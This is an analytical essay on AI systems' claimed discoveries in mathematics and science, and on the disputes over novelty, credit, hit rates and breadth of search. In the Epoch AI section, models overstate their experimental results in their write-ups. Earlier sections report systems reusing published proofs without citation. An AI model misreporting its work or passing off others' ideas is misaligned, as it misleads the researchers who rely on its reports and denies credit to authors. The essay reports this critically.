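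The systems did best where the literature contained something similar. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For First Proof he restated the question for maps that stretch and squeeze triangles, so that nobody could just quote his theorem. Three systems solved the new version, all by translating his published proof. Several answers reused his terms and the letters in his diagrams without citing him, and Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a person who submitted such a solution would be accused of plagiarism.

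Schwartz had predicted this before the test. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. The AI systems were in the same position as that student.

Other answers had no published proof to follow. On a question about random processes, one system found a proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. The systems' arguments also differed from the human proofs on two further problems. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

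In a third round in October, ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that calls public models, solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. Three of the five systems could search the web, but according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the organisers released the solutions only after the evaluation. Rediscovery therefore can't account for these scores. The systems may still have found the key steps in earlier papers, as they did with Schwartz's problem.

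### The ten results of August 2026

On 1 August OpenAI released ten results from an unreleased model, an early version of Astra. All ten came with Lean proofs.

| Problem | What Astra proved |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | New upper limits on how densely equal balls can fill space in high dimensions |
| Codes | Exponentially better limits on the number of binary strings that can all differ from one another in a given number of places |
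| Non-sofic groups | Such groups exist |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | False: an algebra built from a certain kind of group does not always determine the group |
| Arithmetic circuits | New lower limits on the work needed to compute the permanent |
| Quantum parallel repetition | The chance of winning many copies of a two-player game at once falls exponentially |
| Closest vector problem | Finding the nearest point of a lattice is hard even approximately |
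| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume, in every dimension, of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only lattice point inside it |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | A lower limit that grows faster than any exponential (Erdős problem 183) |
| Extremal graph theory | Answers to Erdős problems 146 and 180 |

The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at an existing model's prices, or about $200 per result, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. This excludes the cost of training Astra and seems to exclude failed attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success, though without spending much on each.

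OpenAI said that there had been no progress on the main results of the problems for at least a decade. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objected that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* quotes him as saying that this "points to research misconduct". In a statement, *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, he adds that the 2016 paper was the first hit in a web search for three obvious terms. He suggests that OpenAI may have been careless, or that the model may have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it can't tell where an idea came from. He would prefer to believe the second explanation.

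flyingpenguin's critical blog post *ThanksNOTgiving* notes that OpenAI cited Miller's 2016 paper once, for a preliminary step. So its complaint is that the citation credited Miller with a minor step and not with the argument that mattered.

The non-sofic group is a clearer case, because specialists have set out which parts were already known. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if shuffles of a finite set can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and for more than 25 years nobody knew whether every group was sofic.

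The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where the mathematician Gábor Kun works, explains how the proof uses his results. It supposes that a certain group is sofic and derives a contradiction:

1. Kun had shown that, for groups with a strong rigidity property called property (T), the finite networks that imitate the group split into expanders after a negligible change. An expander is a network in which every part has many links to the rest.
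2. Kun and Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology had shown what follows if a good imitation lives on a single expander. Any group that commutes with the rigid one must then be easy to approximate by finite groups, in a precise sense.
3. Astra found a way to match the separate expanders and extract one imitation to which the theorem of Kun and Thom applies. It then chose a copy of Thompson's group V, which cannot be approximated in that sense, as the commuting group. This gives the contradiction.

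The first two steps appeared in papers from 2016 and 2019, and the third was new. OpenAI's manuscript cites both earlier results as its principal inputs. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, accepted that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, but he criticised the company's publicity for ignoring the two earlier papers, which he thinks show that people had not been stuck. Thom, who had more reason than most to feel overlooked, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

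OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, met the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Scientific American reports that OpenAI also corrected the wording of its announcement. Fournier-Facio, Kun and Thom have since extended the theorem, according to MathWorld. Kakaes mentions in *Transformation* that the Navier–Stokes result in September led to another argument over credit.

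Henry Yuen, a quantum information theorist, was in a similar position to Thom. Quantum parallel repetition concerns games in which two players, who cannot talk to each other but may share entangled particles, each answer a question from a referee. The problem is to find how quickly their chance of winning every game falls when they play n copies at once, given that they cannot always win a single copy. They can coordinate their answers across the copies, so multiplying their chances of winning each one isn't enough. Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance falls at least as fast as some power of 1/n. Astra proved that it falls exponentially.

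Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that the new proof starts where his paper stopped and overcomes the limits of his method, using techniques that he thinks operator theorists probably know collectively. GPT-5.5 had made little progress when he tried it on the problem a month earlier. He complains that the new paper spends pages on routine preparation but introduces the crucial step without comment, so he could perhaps check the proof in an afternoon and still not know why anyone would have tried that approach. The referees for First Proof noticed the same pattern in the answers they read.

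Some of the ten problems may have been open mainly for lack of attention. After OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge gave the list to Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five of them within a day. thezvi quotes this report in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, along with an unnamed insider's joke that when the problem is in your own field, the AI has usually just beaten "dan", the only person who seriously tried it in the last decade. Alpöge knew that the problems were solvable, which made choosing them easy, but a model that people could already use still solved five. Alpöge thought that Fable and Astra had found essentially the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture. If both had been repeating published proofs, their arguments should have matched more often.

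### Would human results pass the same test?

Fournier-Facio criticises the non-sofic proof for joining ideas from earlier papers. The August essay on Schneier on Security sorts the AI results into two groups, counterexamples and uses of known techniques, and calls them low-hanging fruit. It accepts, though, that choosing the right direction and noticing a link between two subjects are forms of creativity.

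Daniel Litt replies that shallow generalisation, applied for long enough, may do much of what mathematicians do. If he is right, the critics describe the AI results correctly but apply a standard that much human work would also fail. First Proof offers a rough check, because its second round required authors to state in advance what was new in their own proofs.

Going by the mathematicians' own descriptions, at least four of the ten human solutions would fail this test. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński call their example a "remix" of a familiar group, and a referee thought that an expert in two recent lines of work could have found it in a few hours. Schwartz adapted his earlier proof. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov say their main new idea was to notice that an inequality in probability follows from a known conjecture about sums. Somebody else had already proved a weak form of that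 conjecture. They describe this "more as a nice note than as a fundamental breakthrough". The solution to the question about random processes applied existing methods with estimates borrowed from another area, and needed people who knew each.

Others would pass. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four or five months on an argument that they consider quite unlike earlier work, and in Sucharit Sarkar's problem the new part was a definition. The sample is biased in both directions. The organisers asked for problems that need a nonstandard insight, which should exclude the most routine work, but they limited proofs to eight pages, which excludes long developments of theory. So the check can't show what share of results would pass in mathematics as a whole. It does suggest that a rule strict enough to disqualify the non-sofic proof would also disqualify much of what good mathematicians publish.

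Litt's argument depends on whether deep results can be broken into shallow steps. Calculations of how much search is needed support him when they can, but not when a result requires a strange step.

Compared with human results, the AI results do worse on crediting earlier work than on originality. A mathematician who used Schwartz's proof or Miller's argument would normally know where it came from, and referees would expect her to cite it. The models often omit the source, and the labs have not always supplied it.

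### How to check whether a result is new

A literature search cannot prove that a result is new. Searches also miss earlier work more often than one might expect, as the fall from nine to four in DeepMind's count shows. Sometimes there is no obvious phrase to search for. Marshall Hall, for example, published a counterexample to Erdős problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a carefully compiled collection of open problems for testing AI, had to drop one when a second review found the answer in print. LLMs have improved these searches, and GPT-5 found papers that Bloom had missed. For an obscure problem, the best check available is probably a specialist searching with an LLM.

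Dates give stronger evidence about whether a model has remembered an answer, because it cannot have memorised a solution that first appeared after its training data ended. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) appears to split 398 problems in theoretical computer science at each model's cut-off date. On its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17.6% of one group and 21.3% of the other. Chance could easily produce that gap, so memorised answers probably explain little of the model's score. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, also controls what a model can look up. Its test on 68 open conjectures blocks internet access and gives the model 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

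These precautions don't rule out that the key step of a proof is much older than the answer. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that because companies hide their training data and transcripts, outsiders can't refute the claim that a model reasoned its way to a result. This is too strong for unpublished problems, since a model can't copy a proof that nobody has released. But it does apply to disputes like Miller's, and even more to private sources. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, reports that Thom had discussed related mathematics with ChatGPT in the months before August and asked OpenAI whether Astra had used those conversations. Mark Sellke of OpenAI replied that this "did not happen", which Thom has no way to check.

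Leading LLMs judged novelty poorly in one test. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, asked six of them to grade research ideas from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel), using a collection of 1,381 ideas that experts had graded. The models' written reasons resembled the experts', but their grades did not, and nearly all were 3 or 4. The best model scored 17.1 out of 100 on a measure that gives each of the five grades equal weight, where random grading would score up to about 20. Reading the grades from a model's internal activity before it wrote its answer worked better, but the best score was still only about 25. All the ideas were in machine learning, and experts can disagree about novelty too.

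*Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that scores an idea's novelty without relying on a model's judgement. From 28 million papers, the program finds the 100 closest in meaning to the idea. It then measures how crowded the area around the idea and each of these neighbours is, using the average distance to the 50 nearest papers. The novelty score is the number of neighbours whose surroundings are at least as crowded as the idea's. Given one novel and one familiar paper, the program scores the novel one higher 82% of the time in computer science and 77% of the time in medicine.

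However, Wang and colleagues counted recent papers from leading venues as novel and much-cited older papers as familiar. A much-cited paper has many imitators, so there are many papers similar to it. A forgotten paper has few, so somebody who rediscovered its result would probably get a high score for novelty.

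## Does the method work where findings need experiments?

The argument from search depends on a verifier, which in mathematics is Lean's kernel. Other fields have no equivalent, because a claim about a disease or a material can follow every rule of logic and grammar and still be false. Researchers have to test it with an experiment, which costs money, may take months and sometimes gives the wrong answer.

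### Why the data do not settle the question

Suppose a scientist measures some quantity y at x = 1, 2 and 3 and gets the values 1, 2 and 3. The formula y = x fits perfectly, but so does

y = x + k(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number k, because the extra term is zero at all three points. Reasoning about these formulas will never show which is true. A measurement at x = 4 would help, since the plain formula predicts 4 and the others predict 4 + 6k. But even if the answer is 4, one can add a different term that vanishes at all four points. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by data.

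In the 1840s Semmelweis worked at a Vienna hospital where far more mothers died in the clinic staffed by doctors than in the one staffed by midwives. Crowding, rough examinations, the position in which women gave birth and dread of the priest who visited the dying could each have explained the difference. He ruled these out by comparing the clinics and changing one thing at a time. When the doctors began washing their hands in chlorinated lime, deaths in their clinic fell to about the midwives' level. This still didn't settle the cause, because his numbers fit two explanations equally well: his own, that the doctors had been carrying matter from corpses, and the bacteria that later researchers identified.

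An LLM can help here, because its prior favours the kinds of explanation that have worked before. It would rank y = x above the alternatives, as a scientist would. It can also suggest the experiment that best separates the remaining hypotheses. If there are 1,000, and each experiment reliably rules out half of those left, ten experiments are enough to leave one, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Real experiments rarely split the hypotheses so evenly or give such reliable results. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment tests a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments and the sample, so when a prediction fails, any of them may be wrong.

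### How many hits are real

Suppose an LLM proposes 1,000 hypotheses of the form "this compound slows that cancer", and 1% of them are true. A laboratory tests them all with an assay that detects 80% of the true ones but also gives a positive result for 5% of the false ones. It gets positive results for 8 of the 10 true hypotheses and about 50 of the 990 false ones. Only about one in seven positive results is correct, and the laboratory can't tell which ones from this assay alone.

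Producing more hypotheses of the same quality does not improve that proportion, but producing better ones does:

| Hypotheses tested | Share that are true | True hits | False hits | Share of hits that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 16 | 99 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |

In proof search, a better prior helps far more than a faster machine because the chances of choosing the right step multiply over many steps. When findings need experiments, each hypothesis needs its own test, so doubling the share of true hypotheses yields the same number of true hits as doubling the number of tests, but without adding false hits.

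Repeating the assay helps a great deal if its errors are random. A second test of the 58 hits leaves about 6 true and 2 or 3 false ones, and a third leaves about 5 true ones and usually no false ones. The two repeats add fewer than 70 tests to the original thousand, but the three rounds together miss about half of the true hypotheses. Many errors are not random, though. A compound that happens to glow in the colour the assay measures will give a false positive every time. The laboratory then needs a different kind of test, which usually costs more, and the last tests of a drug are on people.

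*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes feedback in biomedicine as sparse, late and noisy, with each test only partly informative. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) warns that large numbers of hypotheses without reliable ways to check them could hold science back. The table gives some support to this warning, since a laboratory that follows up every hit will spend most of its effort on false ones.

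### Drugs, bacteria and binders

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. A scientist describes a goal in plain language, and agents built on Gemini search the literature, propose hypotheses and criticise them. The system ranks the hypotheses in a tournament of pairwise debates and rewrites the best for another round. An LLM judges the debates, so a high rank reflects only the LLM's judgement. Google therefore asked laboratories to test some of the output.

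While looking for new uses for existing compounds, the system proposed that KIRA6, an experimental compound, would work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. In the laboratory, KIRA6 slowed the growth of leukaemia cells at low concentrations. The system also suggested three kinds of protein as drug targets for liver scarring, and a group at Stanford tested drugs against them on human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs against two of the three reduced the scarring. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which doctors already prescribe for a cancer. These are real successes, but only at an early stage of testing, and most compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish never help a patient.

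The most famous result from Google's co-scientist is about pieces of DNA that make their own shells and spread inside them between bacteria. The shells need tails, which the DNA takes from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's tail usually fits only certain bacteria, so it was puzzling that identical pieces of this DNA turned up in many species. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had spent years on the question and had concluded, but not yet published, that the shells can pick up tails from many different phages. The co-scientist ranked that hypothesis first after two days.

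In March 2025 New Scientist reported that the system had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's group about how these elements take tails from phages. When the researchers wrote it, they thought that the shells could use only tails from phages in the same cell. They later learned that the shells can also use loose tails outside the cell. The system may have found the answer because it ignored that assumption, which had held the researchers back. Penadés agreed that all the pieces were already in print, but separately. The case therefore resembles Schwartz's Möbius problem, in that the answer was new but its main ingredients were in the literature. It is weaker evidence than the drug tests in one respect, because the experiment came before the hypothesis and Google's researchers knew there was an answer to find.

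Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, covered more of the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and analysis. In May 2025 FutureHouse reported applying it to the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin's agents read the literature and proposed that a drug might help by making the cells behind the retina better at swallowing debris. Researchers tested a first set of compounds that Robin suggested, and an agent analysed the measurements. The best compound blocked an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then proposed an experiment on gene activity to find out why it worked, and suggested more compounds. In the second round ripasudil, an eye drop that Japan approved for glaucoma in 2014, made the cells swallow about 7.5 times as much as untreated cells did.

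Doctors already had the drug, and researchers already suspected that poor clearing of debris plays a part in the disease. Robin connected the two, much as Swanson connected fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Swanson's proposal later passed a clinical trial, while Robin's result comes from cultured cells. Nature's *AI systems devise hypotheses and ways to test them* (2026) describes agents that generate biomedical hypotheses as moving towards a laboratory cycle with AI in every step, but people still did all the laboratory work for Robin.

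These cases are single successes, so they are weak evidence about hit rates. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) provides better evidence. It reports that two Claude models designed binders, which are proteins meant to stick to a chosen target, against 15 targets. Each design is in effect a hypothesis that a particular sequence will bind. Adaptyv, an outside company with an automated laboratory, tested the designs and helped release the sequences and data. Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of its designs bound, depending on the set-up, compared with 10–15% typically in the field.

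If 12% of designs bind, a laboratory must test 24 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If 28% bind, it needs to test only 10. The comparison is rough because the typical rate comes from other projects with other targets, and a binder needs much more development to become a drug. Still, this result looks more like the successes in mathematics than any other biological result on record does, probably because the test is quick and the question has a fairly definite answer.

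### The 950 agents

Anthropic formed a biology group with its own laboratory in the spring of 2026. The group announced its first result on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd pattern in bacterial DNA, a row of identical repeats separated by short pieces of other DNA. These pieces turned out to guide an enzyme that cuts the DNA of viruses, and researchers made the system into a tool for editing genes.

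Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that scientists gave the agents a single brief, which was to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, with no human input. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

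The discovery came from a side investigation. Researchers had already catalogued one of these enzymes in a jumbo phage, an unusually large type of phage. While reading the raw DNA beside the enzyme's gene, an agent noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them. These arrays contain 3 to 21 copies of a unit about 200 letters long and lie next to a gene for a partner protein. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

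Experiments have established only a little about ART. Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection, so the array probably has a function. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or acts on these RNAs, and nobody has shown that ART edits genes.

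In their preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues make a good case that how the discovery was made matters. An ordinary program for mining DNA databases sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses oddities outside that list. Human experts notice such oddities but cannot read billions of sequences. An LLM might be able to notice them at that scale. But the agents used a total of 215.6 million tokens, or about 1,000 for each cluster of enzymes, while an ART array alone can run to 4,200 letters. They cannot have read every stretch of DNA closely, and must have relied on programs to decide where to look.

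Many biologists were unimpressed. Lucas Harrington wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what the system does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. According to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review described the agents' work as laboratory grunt work and not a discovery, but accepted that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few is legitimate science and notable for a general-purpose chatbot.

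The history of CRISPR supports Harrington. Researchers in Japan described the repeats in 1987, but others did not show by experiment that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007, or that people could program the enzyme until 2012. More recently, Feng Zhang's group at MIT started from the part of a CRISPR enzyme that holds the guide RNA and looked for new systems with something similar, according to the McGovern Institute. The group found repeat arrays, mostly in phages, then identified the guides and used them to cut chosen DNA in human cells. Anthropic announced ART before reaching that stage. Zhang called the ART work "genuinely intriguing" and thought it merited further study, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

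How much credit the agents deserve for the find is also in dispute. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems do grunt work well when experts direct them, and noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. People chose the class of enzyme and the database beforehand, which greatly narrowed the search.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen went further and said his unpublished doctoral work had described essentially the same finding. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. Recul reports that Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately and says he cannot prove that it did. He finds it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part than "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic denies that its team learned from his conversations. Outsiders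 cannot settle this until Mestre's material is public. Even then, a match would show only that he was first, since two groups reading the same databases could easily notice the same repeats.

### Where experiments are cheap

Slow and costly experiments do not seem to be the only obstacle, because AI systems also fell short in a test of machine-learning research, where an experiment is a program that runs on a computer. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the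 task.

Kirgis and colleagues had published a less artificial test in July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents worked on two research questions from unpublished projects and did all the engineering themselves. The researchers behind the projects judged the results and rejected both. The agents could evidently build and run the experiments, so their weakness was presumably in choosing experiments or interpreting the results.

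Experiments that are easy to run can still mislead. Suppose a model tries 100 changes to a training method, none of which has any effect, and chance alone makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the 100 will typically seem to beat the original by about 1.25 points. If the model reports its best run, it will report an improvement that does not exist, even though every score was measured correctly. Rerunning the best change several times guards against this, but under a fixed budget it leaves fewer runs for trying new changes.

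Three problems are too few to support a general verdict, and Epoch AI's comparison is hard on the models because it sets them against a human method already known to work, while most human attempts to improve training presumably fail too. Google's ERA, which searches for scientific software, beat the best published methods on some tasks, but people had already chosen the problem and the way to score solutions. In the newer tests, the models had to find an idea worth testing, and they fell short at that step.

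### Is the speed of testing the limit?

Defenders of the argument from search can reply that LLMs already produce more good ideas than laboratories can test. State of AI, which publishes an annual report on the field, calls experimental access the bottleneck in biology, chemistry and materials science. By the arithmetic above, a laboratory that tests twice as many hypotheses of the same quality finds twice as many true ones, which is a real gain even though false hits double too. The machine learning results are evidence against this reply as a general account, because tests there are fast and the ideas were still poor. Closed-loop laboratories could show whether it holds in other fields, because they speed up testing. Software chooses each experiment, robots carry it out and the result informs the next choice.

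The clearest success is in enzyme engineering. Singh, Lane and colleagues (2025) built a system, described in *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, that needs only a protein's sequence and a measurable score, such as the enzyme's activity. Models, including a language model of proteins, propose changes to the sequence. Robots make and measure the variants, and another model learns from the measurements and helps to pick the next batch. According to CABBI (2025), a bioenergy research centre that took part in the work, the system ran four rounds over four weeks, with fewer than 500 variants of each enzyme. It made one of two enzymes 26 times as active. It made the other 16 times as active and increased its preference for the desired starting material 90-fold.

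A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 variants with a single change and about 4 × 10¹³ with four changes. Nobody can make them all, so the result depended on a good prior as well as on fast robots. The system is close to FunSearch in design, with a robot in place of the evaluator, and it has the same limits. People chose the enzymes and the score, and finding a better enzyme does not show why it is better. Stephan Lane, one of the lead researchers, called the work "a step toward a self-driving lab" in an account from the Institute for Genomic Biology at the University of Illinois.

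A robotic laboratory at Berkeley, the A-Lab, had more trouble establishing what it had made. In 2023 it tried to make 58 inorganic materials that calculations had predicted to be stable. Language models trained on published recipes suggested how to make them. The essayist Uzwyshyn recounts that the lab reported 41 successes in seventeen days, and that other chemists then questioned how many of the materials it had truly made. Their re-examination, published in 2024, concluded that the lab had found no new materials. The A-Lab had used software to identify its products from the pattern that X-rays make when they scatter off a powder. The critics argued that in about two thirds of the cases the predictions had neglected disorder. In these cases, the predicted compound had each element in its own place in the crystal, but the real product was probably a known material in which elements share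 places.

Underdetermination also affected the verifier. One X-ray pattern fitted a new compound only slightly better than a known one, and the software selected the new one. Faster robots would have produced more such mistakes per day. In the enzyme work, the score directly measured what the researchers wanted, so there was much less to misinterpret.

Some automation speeds up research without proposing anything new. Coscientist, a 2023 system from Carnegie Mellon University that is unrelated to Google's, uses an LLM to let chemists operate a laboratory remotely in ordinary language. Its best-known demonstration used reactions that chemists had run for decades. One of its creators told Scientific American that, with the help of such tools, a student who arrived with no programming background was soon doing the computational side of projects himself. That may matter more to a working laboratory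 than a new hypothesis would, but it is not evidence that LLMs can make discoveries by search.

Zitnik judges that the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back is still "often anecdotal" in biomedicine. She proposes that scientists choose the experiments, while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it and revises the hypotheses as results arrive. The record would also include failures, which are missing from most of the cases above. But it would not speed up the slowest tests. Macular degeneration develops over years, so a trial of ripasudil would take a long time however quickly Robin had proposed it.

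## Do language models search more widely than scientists?

When tests are slow, it matters a lot which hypotheses an LLM proposes. Suppose a laboratory can test 20, and each has a 10% chance of being true. If the 20 are unrelated, there is an 88% chance that at least one is true. If they are 20 versions of the same idea, the chance is still about 10%. A model that keeps proposing the same few ideas would only reach familiar findings sooner, whereas the argument from search is that machines will reach findings people have missed.

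*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls breadth the main strength of LLMs, because they can combine research from distant fields and translate between their vocabularies. It also warns that several models with similar training may repeat the same consensus and errors. Although an LLM trains on far more papers than any scientist could read, the fair comparison is with thousands of scientists, who each know a different part of a subject and disagree about what to try.

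### Why familiar ideas crowd out the rest

Training makes common continuations of a text more probable, and a program then draws the model's answer from those probabilities. Suppose a model asked for an idea gives each of ten familiar ideas a probability of 9% and splits the remaining 10% equally among 1,000 unusual ones. In 300 separate requests, it will return familiar ideas about 270 times and unusual ones about 30 times, so the answers will contain only about 40 different ideas.

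Many programs make this worse with a setting called the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares every probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, this makes a familiar idea 810,000 times as likely as an unusual one, up from 900 times. The chance that 300 answers include any unusual idea is then about 4%. A high temperature makes unusual ideas more likely, but it also makes mistakes more likely because programs apply it token by token.

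### Hypotheses for other people's puzzles

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a group led by James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, compared the hypotheses of LLMs with those of working scientists. The group used 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. An LLM extracted the hypotheses from each preprint and, separately, the puzzle they addressed. The researchers discarded any puzzle that came too close to stating a hypothesis. Then 26 LLMs proposed their own hypotheses, given only the puzzle and its background.

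The researchers sent each preprint's authors five of these hypotheses. The authors rated each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, the probability that it was true and their own willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied a total of 25,139 complete sets of ratings.

Bao and colleagues measured how widely the models ranged by placing the hypotheses in an embedding, where similar texts lie close together. Models that answer without a long chain of reasoning, such as GPT-4o, gave a narrow set of hypotheses. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1 covered much more of the space, and the researchers found no significant difference in range between these models and the human authors. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies, perhaps because the companies train on much the same text. The newest models in the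 study date from 2025, so it doesn't show how widely current models range.

Scientists rarely propose null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, and every model proposed them even less often. One example is the hypothesis that speaking two languages does not improve mental control after accounting for differences in wealth and education. In a check on 10,000 journal articles from 2026, about 1% of the human hypotheses predicted no effect, while no model exceeded 0.35%. Some of the gap may exist because the human authors already had preliminary results, but it persisted when the researchers gave the models more background or access to the web.

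Journals publish few null results, so few appear in the models' training data. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant might also make it propose fewer null hypotheses, but the evidence is mixed. Bao and colleagues compared three pairs of raw and assistant models. The assistant version proposed 71% and 91% fewer null hypotheses than the raw one in two pairs, and slightly more in the third.

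The scientists' ratings suggest that people would narrow the search further. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to pursue it was about 0.31 points higher, while an extra point for novelty added only 0.12. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. A wide list of suggestions can therefore still lead to narrow research if scientists mostly choose the probable and familiar ones. The ratings are limited evidence, though, because the scientists had already answered each puzzle themselves and knew that the hypotheses came from an AI.

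Bao and colleagues then looked for narrowing in 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null statements had been falling, but it rose in both fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it rose more in medicine, where more research involves AI. They also embedded each year's papers and calculated each field's centre and its radius, the average distance of the papers from that centre. After 2022 the centres moved faster, and the radius of medicine grew briefly and then shrank.

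These trends fit the survey, but it is unclear whether LLMs caused them, since nobody knows which of the papers' authors used one. Medicine also turned towards Covid-19 in 2020 and away from it later, and that alone could have moved the centre. The researchers tested one simple explanation, that LLMs remove null statements when they edit prose. They had Claude Opus 5.5 polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, and the share of null statements did not change.

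### Many ideas from the same starting point

For years, researchers mostly judged LLM ideas one at a time. In 2024 Si, Yang and Hashimoto had experts in natural language processing write research ideas, and reviewers who compared them blind with an LLM's rated the LLM's as more novel. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 follow-up that carried out ideas of both kinds and found that those rated highly for novelty did not hold up when tested. The survey also notes that scoring ideas individually cannot detect repetition, so an agent could score well on every idea while a whole field's ideas grew more alike.

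Bao and colleagues could not fully test for this either, because each model answered each puzzle only once. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) requested many ideas in the same area. They grouped papers that cite the same earlier work into 155 research areas across 12 fields. In each run, an agent received five related papers and instructions to propose something new. One agent was prompted for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Five agent designs, one of them based on Google's co-scientist, and five LLMs produced 219,655 usable ideas.

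Tang and Yang measured breadth as the average distance between pairs of ideas in an embedding, where distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two ideas. The distance is 0 if the ideas point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The average was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for the human papers, or angles of about 64° and 66°. The gap is small, but it appeared for every agent design, every LLM and every field except mathematics.

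The AI ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers. Their average distance from the middle of the five was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of them. Tang and Yang then used an LLM to separate each idea into a research question and its methods. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% had a new method. New questions were much more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences.

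Some of this narrowness follows from the design of the experiment. The agents had all five papers in front of them, and an idea that draws on all five will naturally lie near their middle, whereas a human paper counted even if it cited only one of the five in passing. The figure of 10.5% is also hard to interpret without a comparable figure for human papers, most of which probably take up an existing question too. Four of the five LLMs were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, but the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range, so a stronger model does not necessarily search more widely.

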